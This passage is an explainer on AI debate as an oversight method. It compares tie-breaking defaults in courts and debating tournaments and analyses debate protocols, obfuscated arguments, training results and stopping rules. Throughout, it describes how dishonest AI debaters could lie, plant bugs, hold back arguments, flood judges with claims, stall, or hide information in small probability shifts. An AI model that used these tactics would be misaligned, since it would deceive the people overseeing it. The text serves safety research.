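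In the billing example, a default against the proposer might lead it to write smaller changes with better tests, but also to avoid useful changes that are hard to explain. The error rate among debated changes wouldn't include changes the proposer never submitted, so the company would have to compare the changes it receives under each default.

### What a debate lacks

A witness who lies in court can go to prison for perjury, but an AI debater that lies risks only a lower reward, and only if its opponent or the judge exposes the lie. The developer can add a penalty for false statements, but someone has to detect them first, and that is especially hard in an obfuscated argument.

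Courts also have appeals, where a more senior judge can correct a misuse of the burden of proof. A training run with thousands of debates has no such check unless the developer adds one. Experts could review a random sample of stalemates and ask whether the judge could reasonably have decided each one on the evidence. Reviewing only the debates in which a debater complains would be less reliable, because some debaters might complain more effectively than others.

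Some legal reasons for deciding who loses a tie don't apply to debaters. Congress favours veterans partly because of what the country owes them, but the engineer doesn't owe either debater anything for past service. Justice Stevens joined the majority in *Schaffer* partly because he thought courts should presume that school officials do their jobs properly. A judge can't presume the same of an AI coding agent when the purpose of the debate is to find out whether its work is safe.

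Trials and AI debates differ most in their evidence. Much of the evidence in a trial, such as a ship's hull or a soldier's medical records, existed before the dispute. Lawyers select and present it, but they usually can't create it to suit a particular judge. AI debaters write their arguments for the judge, and may have trained on thousands of that judge's earlier verdicts. The small detail that breaks a tie could be one a debater included because it has swayed this judge before.

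The engineer should therefore give more weight to evidence that neither debater controls, such as bank records or a test that the engineer designed. The proposer's own tests and comments deserve less weight, because the proposer wrote them along with the code. If one side is ahead only because of its wording, the engineer should treat the debate as a stalemate and apply the default.

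## Who loses a tie in competitive debating

A debating tournament needs a result from every debate, because the results decide who goes through to the later rounds. The judge has to name a winner even when the two sides seem level, whereas a court with a hung jury can hold another trial. The oldest solution is to favour whichever side defends the status quo.

### The presumption for what exists

The English logician Richard Whately set out this idea in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He held that there is a presumption in favour of existing institutions, people accused of a crime, and whoever possesses a piece of property. The burden of proof falls on anyone who challenges them. Someone with the presumption on their side only has to refute the arguments against them.

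Whately described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", which stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He didn't mean that existing institutions are probably good. A person living in a house keeps it until a rival establishes a claim, even if the occupant isn't the rightful owner. In the same way, the engineer can leave the old billing program running without believing that it works well. Sproule (1974), in *The Psychological Burden of Proof*, argued that twentieth-century debating textbooks taught a different concept of presumption from Whately's.

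In US policy debate, an affirmative team proposes a policy change and a negative team opposes it. According to the study-guide site Fiveable, the presumption favours the status quo, so the negative team can win by defending it if the affirmative team fails to meet its burden of proof. A tied debate therefore goes to the negative team, much as the party with the burden of persuasion loses an evenly balanced court case.

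Judges follow this by convention. The National Speech and Debate Association (NSDA), which organises competitions for US schools, has no written rule for a tied policy debate. Its *Policy Debate Ballot* (2014) has one box for each side and no instruction about presumption. The NSDA's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) sets the order and length of the speeches but also leaves close debates to the judge.

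The debating convention sets too low a bar for the billing change. A policy judge can vote for the affirmative's plan if it seems even slightly better than the status quo, but the engineer has to be 99% sure.

### When the critic has its own plan

The negative can also propose a counterplan, which Edwards defines in *Counterplans in Policy Debate* as a policy that competes with the affirmative's plan and is more beneficial on balance. To compete, a counterplan must give the judge a reason to choose between it and the plan.

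The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) have a similar test. Their *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) gives the example of a team proposing that the United States invade Syria. If the opposition replies that the US should invade and also give the new regime economic aid, it has accepted the invasion and isn't opposing anything. If it says that the US should give military aid to rebel groups instead of invading, the judge has a real choice between the two policies.

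A counterplan makes ties harder to settle because both sides want a change. According to Fiveable, some theorists move the presumption to the counterplan and others leave it with the status quo. Either way, the negative takes on a burden of proof for its own plan.

Suppose the critic says that the engineer should reject the 8,000-line change and instead disable the payment button for a minute after each press. A tournament judge would have to vote for either the proposer or the critic, but the engineer can reject both changes. Each change should meet the standard of proof separately, and if both fall short, the engineer should keep the old program. If that isn't possible, perhaps because the old program is leaking card details, a tie should go to whichever change would do less harm if it turned out to be bad.

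WUDC rules also let the opposition choose whether to offer an alternative, and the other side can't demand one. AI debates need the same rule, since a critic can be right that a change is dangerous without knowing how to write a better one.

### Formats with no favoured side

In Lincoln–Douglas debate, another US school format, two students debate a question of values. NSDA's *Lincoln-Douglas Debate Ballot* gives each the burden of proving their side "more valid as a general principle". If the judge finds the two sides equal, neither debater has met that burden, but the judge must still tick one of two boxes.

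An older version of the ballot let the debaters argue about how the judge should decide, including who should have the presumption. AI debaters shouldn't be allowed to do this, because each would argue for the default that helped its own case, and the judge would have a second dispute to settle.

Public forum debate has no "prescribed set of burdens", in NSDA's words. The teams toss a coin before every round. The winner chooses either its side or the speaking order, and the loser makes the other choice. NSDA's *Public Forum Debate Ballot* again requires the judge to pick a winner.

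The coin toss gives both teams a fair chance at whichever side or position has the advantage, but it doesn't break ties or make the verdict more accurate. If an AI judge leans towards merging code, tossing a coin for the proposer's role is fair to the two competing models, but the company still merges bad changes.

WUDC debates have four teams, two on each side of the topic, and the judges must rank all four without ties. They have 15 minutes to reach a consensus, and sometimes get a short extension. If they still disagree, the majority decides each disputed ranking. If the panel splits evenly, the chair's vote breaks the tie. If judges split evenly on the billing change, it would be better to refer the decision than to let one judge's opinion count twice.

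WUDC suggests that the chair begin by asking the other judges for provisional rankings, which they are free to change. NSDA, by contrast, tells its judges not to confer, and at the World Schools Debating Championships three judges each decide independently (WSDC, 2021). Discussion can help a judge who missed an argument, while separate votes show how much the judges disagreed.

### Rules that limit the judge's own opinions

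WUDC asks judges to reason as an "ordinary intelligent voter". This imaginary person follows the news closely, has no specialist knowledge and hasn't made up their mind about the topic. They can understand a complex argument once someone explains it, and they rely on what the debaters said unless it plainly contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. Judges are not allowed to complete a team's argument or supply the other team's reply.

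These restrictions make the result depend less on who is judging, but an AI-debate judge should adopt only some of them. The engineer shouldn't reject a change because they prefer a different coding style. But if the engineer knows that the bank sometimes confirms a payment twice, and neither debater has mentioned it, they should raise it during the debate and let both sides respond, because ignoring it would make the verdict worse.

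Debaters call an argument "dropped" if the other side doesn't answer it. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, written for US tournament judges, tells them to treat a dropped argument as valid even if they disagree with it. At the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), by contrast, an unanswered argument keeps only the strength it had when the team made it, which may be very little if it was implausible. If the other team had no chance to reply, the judges estimate how well the argument would have survived a reply.

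The cautious version is better for AI debate, because an engineer who treated every dropped claim as true would accept any obfuscated argument too long for the critic to answer in full.

Many formats also ban new arguments near the end of a debate. At WUDC, the last opposition speaker may not make new arguments, because nobody can respond to them, and judges ignore any the speaker makes. The speaker may still rebut or defend earlier arguments, or add examples. It can be hard to tell these from new arguments, so judges ask whether a claim raises a new issue that the other side has little ability to answer. NSDA's Lincoln–Douglas judges apply a similar ban to rebuttal speeches. In the school format that SVUDL's *Judging Parliamentary Debate* describes, the opposing team can object to a new argument by calling a point of order.

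In training, the ban on new arguments in the final statement removes a reward for saving an argument until the opponent can't answer it. The ban is more dangerous when people act on the verdict. Suppose the critic first points out in its final statement that line 212 releases the lock too early, and it is right. An engineer who ignores the point will merge a harmful change. It would be better to let the proposer reply, and to penalise the critic if it could have raised the problem sooner.

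Judges must also decide which disagreements, or "clashes", matter most. At WUDC, they consider how important each argument is to what the team has to prove and how well it withstood the replies, rather than how many arguments the team made. Suppose the proposer wins the clashes about prices, speed, currency conversion and existing tests, but the critic wins the one about double charges. The change still isn't safe to merge, even though the proposer won four of the five clashes.

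The *General Debate Judge Guide* recommends that judges defer, where possible, to the debaters' own analysis of which arguments matter most. The engineer shouldn't do this, because the claim under debate, that nobody will be charged wrongly, already makes the double charge decisive.

### How dropped arguments reward volume

Treating dropped arguments as valid gives debaters a reason to make more arguments than their opponents can answer. Many policy debaters read at around 300 words a minute, a practice called spreading.

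Suppose a claim takes 20 seconds to make and 30 seconds to answer. In an eight-minute speech, a debater can make 24 claims, and the opponent can answer 16 of them in the next eight minutes, leaving 8 unanswered. If the first debater speaks twice as fast, 32 of their 48 claims go unanswered. If the opponent also doubles their speed, 16 claims still go unanswered, twice as many as when both spoke at normal speed.

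A 2003 essay in Rostrum, a US debating magazine, complained, on admittedly anecdotal evidence, that many Lincoln–Douglas students spoke too fast for normal educated listeners to understand. The NSDA's ballot for that format includes an instruction to consider only arguments that were clear to the judge. This reduces the reward for speed, but a judge trained to follow fast speech may find much of it clear.

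AI debaters that write their arguments could spread by packing more claims into each statement. A word limit might only encourage dense shorthand. Limiting the number of claims, as Barnes and colleagues did in their structured debates, addresses the problem more directly. The engineer should also be able to disregard a claim that they still can't understand after asking for an explanation.

### Side bias and split panels

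Tournament records can show whether judges favour one side, but only with a large sample. One US judge's public record lists 62 decisions for the affirmative and 73 (54%) for the negative. Tossing a fair coin 135 times would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 40% of the time. A researcher would need about 1,200 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 54–46 bias.

Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer have assembled a large open dataset of college Lincoln–Douglas debates to test for side bias. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, they tested for it over twelve years, both overall and on particular topics.

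The individual judge's record also shows how panels voted in five debates at one tournament in August 2024. The judges were unanimous in three and split in two, but five debates are far too few to estimate how often judges disagree. One of the debates had two judges, who voted for different sides, and the record lists the result as a 1–1 split. A tournament can therefore leave a tie unbroken if its scoring allows each side half the votes, as the graded rewards in some AI debates do.

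Judges' politics may also affect results. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a Texas Tech University thesis, found signs of political bias in tournament data on parliamentary debates and in survey responses about how people judge them.

A bias towards the negative could come from the presumption, the order of speeches or a topic on which the negative has better arguments, so it wouldn't prove that judges were making mistakes. Most debating topics have no agreed answer, so tournament records can't show how often judges choose the correct side.

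### A proposal to borrow the rules of policy debate

In 2026, a former high-school policy debater proposed using policy debate's rules in AI debate, in response to experiments in which trained AI critics saved their best criticism for the last turn. Policy debate makes this harder because it bans new arguments in the last four speeches and gives the affirmative the final one. The debater also suggested cross-examination, separate AI agents for different roles, and repeat debates in which the models swap sides.

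Two other former competitive debaters who had experimented with AI debate were sceptical and thought human debating was more useful as a guide to what could go wrong. One, a former champion, said that debaters learn to speak very quickly and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it, and had seen something similar in a few AI experiments. The other said that policy and Lincoln–Douglas debate had degenerated under competitive pressure, leaving little fixed except the two sides, the speech times and an announced topic that the debaters often didn't discuss. The proposal's author agreed that the plans and counterplans in policy debate are ridiculous, but still thought its rules could help with AI debaters that exploit the format.

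There is also a mathematical objection to a strict ban on new arguments. Policy debaters have to present their whole case in the opening speeches. If an AI debate worked this way, it could settle only questions in a class called MA, those for which a fast judge can check one complete written argument, using random checks if necessary. The 2018 protocol can reach PSPACE, which is probably much larger, because the debaters expand only the part of the argument they disagree about. A strict ban would prevent this.

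One of the sceptics suggested a narrower ban, under which an argument must either appear in the first speech or respond directly to something new. If the proposer made a new claim about how long the lock lasts, the critic could answer by citing line 212. But the critic couldn't use its last statement to raise an unrelated currency bug it could have mentioned earlier.

Even a well-designed tournament rule has a different purpose from a rule for AI debate. Students in tournaments argue both sides of a topic, and organisers want the more skilful team to win from either side. If the true side always won, the coin toss for sides would decide every public forum debate. An AI developer wants the honest debater to win every time, even against a more skilful dishonest one.

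Having two AI models swap sides helps tell these results apart. If the same model wins from both sides, the judge is probably rewarding its skill. If the same side wins whichever model defends it, the verdict depends less on the debaters, but the judge could still be biased towards that side. The developer can check for this bias using claims known to be true or false.

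## Debate protocols that reject fragile arguments

Courts and tournaments settle ties with a separate rule, which the judge applies after the arguments end. A debate protocol can instead build the default verdict into its scoring, so the debaters know from the start who loses if neither can find a flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, the proposer wins in that case, while prover-estimator debate favours the critic. A protocol published in October 2026 makes the proposer lose whenever its argument is fragile, meaning a few errors could overturn the conclusion.

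### Writing out the whole argument

In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, the proposer writes out every step of its argument. The critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the step is wrong, the critic wins. If it is right, or if the critic has no objection, the proposer's answer stands. The protocol is called doubly-efficient because it limits both the honest debater's work and the judge's.

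Ruling for the proposer by default makes sense here because the argument is complete. Each step is small enough for a person to judge, and the debaters are supposed to be good at predicting that judgement. An honest critic can therefore find any false step, so if it doesn't point one out, that is strong evidence that there isn't one.

People often disagree about a step, and a fuller version of the protocol allows for this. In one example, the proposer is a model reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If the critic disputes the prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

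How close a prediction must be to the observed share depends on a number *K*, which limits how much small errors can add up. If the chance of a "yes" to each question changes by at most one percentage point, the chance that the whole argument ends in "yes" changes by less than *K* points. With *K* = 1, the judge rejects a prediction that is off by 1/600 or more. Measuring the share that precisely takes millions of opinions on the disputed step. These constants come from a proof, and a practical version would have to relax them. But the number of opinions grows with *K*², and *K* can be as large as the number of steps when every step matters, so even this protocol works best on arguments that tolerate small errors.

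The tolerance also lets the proposer shift its predictions slightly to convey information about something other than the question under debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analysed this strategy in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Small shifts don't change who wins, but the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A sound protocol therefore guarantees the verdict but doesn't control what else the judge learns from the transcript. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for shifts that persist over several rounds.

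The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the argument. For the billing change, the proposer would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. An AI may also rely on shortcuts it learned in training. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version of its reasoning that a person could check might then be as long as the entire training dataset.

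Expanding only the disputed part would save a lot of work. If an argument has 1,000 steps that an AI can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge, the full version has a million steps. Writing the short version and expanding one step takes only 2,000. But the critic has to know which step to dispute, and it doesn't know this when the argument is obfuscated.

### Making the proposer find the mistake

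Prover-estimator debate expands only part of the argument but doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. They call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator, because the critic's only task is to estimate probabilities. The revised protocol works like this:

1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
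2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is to be true.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. The prover gains if this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
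5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last subclaim. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer, again depending on the direction it named.

If *p* is the estimator's earlier probability and *v* is the one implied by its new answers, the prover's average reward in a round is:

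*w* × *s* × (*v* − *p*)

Here *s* is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". In the last round, *v* is the judge's answer, 1 or 0. The estimator receives the negative of what the prover receives.

The weight *w* grows by a factor ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the weights are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's check has a weight of 1. The prover also gets up to 1/256 at the start, depending on how much the estimator agrees with its answer.

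Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. According to the estimator, the main claim is false, exactly one subclaim is false, and each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them.

The prover then picks a subclaim for the judge to check and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9, so its average gain is zero. The average gain from saying "too high" is also zero. The prover can expect to gain only if it knows where the estimator is wrong, so the estimator "wins if neither player can locate a flaw".

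This reasoning fails if the prover knows more than the estimator. A prover that planted the bug could always pick a true subclaim, say "too low", and collect 0.1 without risk. Irving, replying to a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, said the protocol needs the estimator to know what the prover knows. The debaters could be copies of one model, and the estimator could read the prover's reasoning. A much stronger prover could still make arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

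### Why only true claims need stability

The protocol's soundness guarantee is that, for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, where *d* is the number of splits. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a prover that is right about half the time earns an average of at most about 1/512 per debate. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, but it can limit the reward even when the subclaims are obfuscated.

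Completeness also requires that an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is ρ-stable. Such a prover gets at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, or 1/256 here. An argument is ρ-stable if an estimator that is wrong by at most ε about each subclaim can be wrong by at most ρε about the claim those subclaims support.

Stability protects an honest prover from an estimator that pretends to have doubts. Suppose the estimator says that a true claim is certainly false, which deprives the prover of its opening payoff of 1/256. To stay consistent, the estimator must also misstate the subclaims. With ρ = 4, an error of 1 about the main claim requires an error of at least 1/4 about some subclaim, then 1/16 at the next split and 1/64 at the one after. The prover follows the largest error down to the judge, whose check has a weight of 1. The estimator gains 1/256 from the lie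 but loses 1/64 at the check, so it ends up worse off.

If every claim in the argument depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, the estimator can divide its error by ten at each split and reach the judge with an error of only 1/1,000. It still gains 1/256 at the start, so it does better by lying, and the honest prover gets about a quarter of what it would have got with a stable argument. Soundness doesn't need stability, because in that case the honest debater is the estimator and has no false doubt to hide.

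The July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability. The 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving let the estimator give each subclaim's probability as if it knew the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition measures the error in each subclaim's overall probability, which the debaters carry into the next round.

The correction matters when several subclaims could be wrong together. Suppose 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, so 17 of them would have to be bad for the majority to disappear. If each paper independently has a 10% chance of being bad, the chance of losing the majority is only about 0.02%. But an estimator could instead assign a 39% chance to a random group of 17 supporting papers being bad and a 61% chance to all the papers being fine. Each supporting paper still has about a 10% chance of being bad, but the chance of losing the majority is now 39%.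 An honest prover must be able to survive this kind of doubt too.

A prover can make a fragile argument more stable by giving several pieces of evidence for each subclaim and relying on the majority. If three independent tests are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if the proposer of the billing change wrote all three tests with the same mistaken idea of when a payment is "in progress", they may all be wrong in the same cases, and the majority is then no more reliable than one test. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, so wrongly assuming that it is can let a false claim through.

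The estimator's task also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, because it has to give a probability for every combination of answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, but 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹, so the prover must split each claim into only a few parts. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to train the estimator either, because it constructs one by repeatedly correcting its errors, which requires already knowing the right answers.

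### Losing at once for a fragile argument

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol in October 2026:

1. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If its answers don't support the claim, it loses.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ, the proposer loses immediately.
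3. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debaters repeat the process on it.
4. At the bottom, a person decides the last subclaim. The proposer wins if its answer matches theirs.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is critical if reversing the proposer's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. The critic gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total:

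minimise Σ *t*ᵢ, subject to Σ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 over every critical set

In the example of the 99 published papers, if the proposer lists 66 as support, every critical set contains at least 17 of them. The critic can give each listed paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 4. If the proposer lists only 50, each one alone is a critical set and needs a weight of 1. The sensitivity is then 50, and the critic would have to check all 50 papers.

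| Papers listed as support | Errors needed to lose the majority | Sensitivity | Result with a limit of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | proposer loses |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | proposer loses |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | proposer loses |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | debate continues |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | debate continues |

In this example, a limit of 4 raises the threshold from a simple majority to a two-thirds majority. A proposer that correctly reports 60 supporting papers loses even though its claim is true.

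The weights also determine how often the critic should pick each subclaim. Suppose the billing change is safe if the new lock works and most of 99 customer accounts pass a check, and the proposer says that the lock works and 66 accounts pass. The lock gets a weight of 1, because an error about it alone would reverse the conclusion. Each of the 66 accounts gets 1/17. The weights add up to about 4.9, so the critic should examine the lock about 20% of the time and each of those accounts about 1% of the time.

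If the conclusion is false, the proposer's wrong answers must form a critical set, with weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. The critic therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which answers are wrong. It only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. This holds even if the proposer planted the error.

The chances multiply at each level, so with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. Repeating the protocol 293 times raises that to at least 99%, since (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 0.01. Each run needs at most one human judgement, so this takes at most 293 judgements. Splitting each claim into 99 parts for three levels produces 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom, and checking them all would take about 3,300 times as many judgements. If the rules allowed a sensitivity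 of 50, reaching 99% would take about 576,000 runs.

These figures assume the person never makes a mistake. If the person wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest proposer has about a 5% chance of getting through 293 runs without a loss.

The limit on sensitivity also applies to each split separately, so a fragile argument can pass if the proposer divides it into small enough pieces. A claim that depends on four subclaims all being true has a sensitivity of 4. After five such splits, the argument has 1,024 steps that must all be true. Each run has a 1/1,024 chance of catching a single false step. Catching it with 99% probability takes more than 4,700 runs, so reading all 1,024 steps would be quicker. The rules therefore also need to limit the number of levels.

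### Stronger guarantees and a lower bound

A split is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity is at most ρ, so the 2026 protocol accepts the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate. But its guarantees are stronger. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that a debater does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever its opponent does. This holds for each individual question, although catching a lie reliably takes many runs.

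Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best reply. For each dishonest prover there is an estimator that beats it, but beating a different prover may require a different estimator. If training changes the prover, the estimator has to adapt, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The result also applies only on average. A prover that answers 99% of questions correctly satisfies it, even if one of its wrong answers is about the change that would overcharge every customer.

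Li and colleagues expect training to be easier when honesty is dominant, but they haven't tested this.

They did prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose the argument has *d* levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. To reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, a judge needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* human judgements. For 99% reliability with ρ = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 63, compared with 293 for the protocol. The minimum applies even if an honest critic helps the judge and both can see the whole argument. If they check too few claims at the bottom level, they will probably miss a small set whose answers could reverse the conclusion.

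This lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the protocol can ask a person questions but can't use any knowledge of how they reach their answers. The bound also assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a checker needs only one query and no second debater if the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a type of formula whose values at different points are linked. Databases can be put in this form. Doing the same for human judgement would require having something like the code that produces it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

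Chen and colleagues also have a method for arguments that still hold when a small share of the answers are wrong. It again needs only one AI, so it doesn't have to assume that two debaters are equally capable and that one is honest. But it treats all answers as equally important, so it would not suit the billing argument above, where a single error about the lock reverses the conclusion.

### True arguments that lose

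Protocols that penalise fragility also reject some correct arguments. If a claim depends on 30 steps that must all be true, its sensitivity is 30. If the protocol limits sensitivity to 4, a proposer who presents those steps together loses even if every one is correct. Mathematical proofs usually depend on all of their steps in this way.

A limit on sensitivity would reject both arguments about RSA-2048, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The argument about factors depends on every range, and the one about the primality test depends on every step.

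In a 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that the mathematics impressed her, but she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. Irving agreed. When Pfau asked her to elaborate, Barnes said she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Her original post never denied that a judge could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was telling those arguments apart from large honest ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved her original examples.

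Barnes's objection applies to the 2026 protocol too, but both protocols improve on ignoring suspicious arguments. The critic can say that the conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps, which the judge can verify from the structure of the argument, instead of saying only that there is a mistake somewhere. An honest proposer also learns what it has to provide, such as separate tests of the billing program that don't all depend on one assumption.

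If the proposer loses because its argument is fragile, that doesn't show that its claim is false. The developer should record such a loss separately from one in which the judge found a false subclaim, because the two call for different responses. An engineer can ask the proposer for a sturdier argument if the first was fragile, but a false subclaim is a specific error to investigate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would keep the protocol from rejecting fragile arguments that debaters can state formally, but it wouldn't help with a long chain of ordinary judgements about what customers will do.

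Another idea is to test whether the proposer could have known that its subclaims were true. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the critic creates a similar problem with a hidden answer, called a trapdoor. For the argument about factors, the critic multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the proposer whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. The critic knows the answer, so it can catch a false claim by the copy. If the copy admits that it doesn't know, that casts doubt on the proposer's confidence about RSA-2048.

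A planted problem, like the hidden bugs used to test a critic, has to be as hard as the real one. The copy may also recognise that the problem was planted. For some problems in cryptography, creating an example with a known answer is as hard as solving one. According to a reply to a comment on the post, nobody had found a useful way to define when two problems are similar enough.

### An attempt to train the debaters

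Guan and Hou tried to teach small language models the prover-estimator debate protocol. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge.

With the smallest, one-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 during training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the model hardly changed from its original version. In one debate from a three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the reading passage.

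The prover received little training. Guan and Hou ran at most 100 training iterations with the smallest model and updated the prover only once every five iterations, about 20 times in all. They also trained the estimator directly on the larger models' answers to the subclaims. In the protocol, the estimator's reward depends on what the prover gains or loses, so the experiment didn't test whether that incentive would teach the estimator to give good probabilities.

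They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn, and say scale isn't the only cause. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested only small models and name limited computing power as a likely cause. They don't think the result refutes the protocol.

They did not test obfuscation in their shallow debates, and they plan to leave that test until last. They would first make sure the judge's answers are reliable, then train the estimator on well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are accurate, and only then train both debaters together.

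## Deciding when to stop the debate

After three rounds of the billing debate, the engineer is 55% sure that the change is safe. Another round might reveal the line of code that settles the question, or it might only repeat the first three. A rule for when to stop also changes how the debaters behave, because the side that would win if the debate stopped now has an incentive to end it, while the other side has an incentive to prolong it. The side favoured by the default verdict can win by keeping the engineer undecided until time runs out.

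### A fixed number of rounds

The simplest rule is to set the number of rounds in advance, often after a small trial. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a trial in which three AI agents debated 50 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy and agreement both levelled off by about the fourth round, so the main experiments used four. But these averages don't show how questions differ. Morandi (2026) points out in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* that agents agree on easy questions in the first round and may still disagree on hard ones after the fifth.

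A fixed limit also rewards delay. In the looping example, the honest debater needed five choices in a row to reach a line the engineer could check, and a fair coin decided who chose each time. Within 20 rounds, it gets five in a row only 25% of the time. Otherwise the debate ends first and the default verdict applies. By delaying, a dishonest critic can block a good change if the default is rejection, and a dishonest proposer can get a harmful change merged if the default is acceptance.

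### Letting the judge decide

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge decided when to end the debate. The 19 participants, most from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters argued about science-fiction stories the judge had not read, and could quote short passages as evidence. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers, then either ended the debate or asked for another round.

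The judge's score was:

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who is 80% sure, and is right 80% of the time at that confidence, expects to score −0.72 before the penalty. At 90%, the expected score is −0.47, so the gain from 80% to 90% offsets the penalty for about five extra rounds. A judge who is 99.5% sure should stop, because even complete certainty would add less than the 0.05 penalty for another round.

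The 154 debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and the judges were right 84% of the time. When judges questioned a single debater, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they took 4.0 rounds and were right 74% of the time.

In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped too early. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other, and in another 8%, immediately after changing their mind. These percentages are rough because there were only about 25 wrong verdicts, but they suggest that a dishonest debater could exploit the rule by making its most striking claim early and hoping the judge stops before hearing the reply. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind.

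Judges can also continue for too long. When GPT-4 played the debaters, debates lasted an average of 3.8 rounds and the judges learned almost nothing. Their average score was −1.20, while a judge who stopped at once and gave each answer 50% would have scored −1. More than a third of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared earlier in the same debate.

The engineer also can't stop the debate just because the judge is 99% confident. In the debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues warn that some debates may end in stalemate because the arguments are too complex for the judge. They hope the judge would then report being unsure, but an overconfident judge may not.

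Their scoring formula treats both kinds of error alike, which doesn't suit the billing change. The engineer should ask whether another round could change the decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next round raises the engineer's belief from 55% to 99.5%, and that otherwise it will stay near 50%. At 99.5%, the expected loss is 0.495 for merging and 0.995 for rejecting, a saving of 0.5. Leaving referral aside, the round is therefore worth 0.05 on average. If the effort of reading it outweighs that, the engineer should stop and reject the change.

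### Making the debaters pay

Barnes and Christiano let the debaters decide. At the end of each round, both state whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one would, it gives up those points and chooses which disputed claim comes next. If both would, a random draw determines which of them does this. If neither would, the debate ends.

The right fee is hard to set. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the engineer is currently equally likely to choose either side. The honest debater again needs five choices in a row. If its opponent never accepts the fee, the honest debater is charged five times to gain 0.5, so any fee below 0.1 is worthwhile. If the opponent always accepts the fee to return to the same question, the debate lasts 62 rounds on average, and each side is charged for 31 of them.

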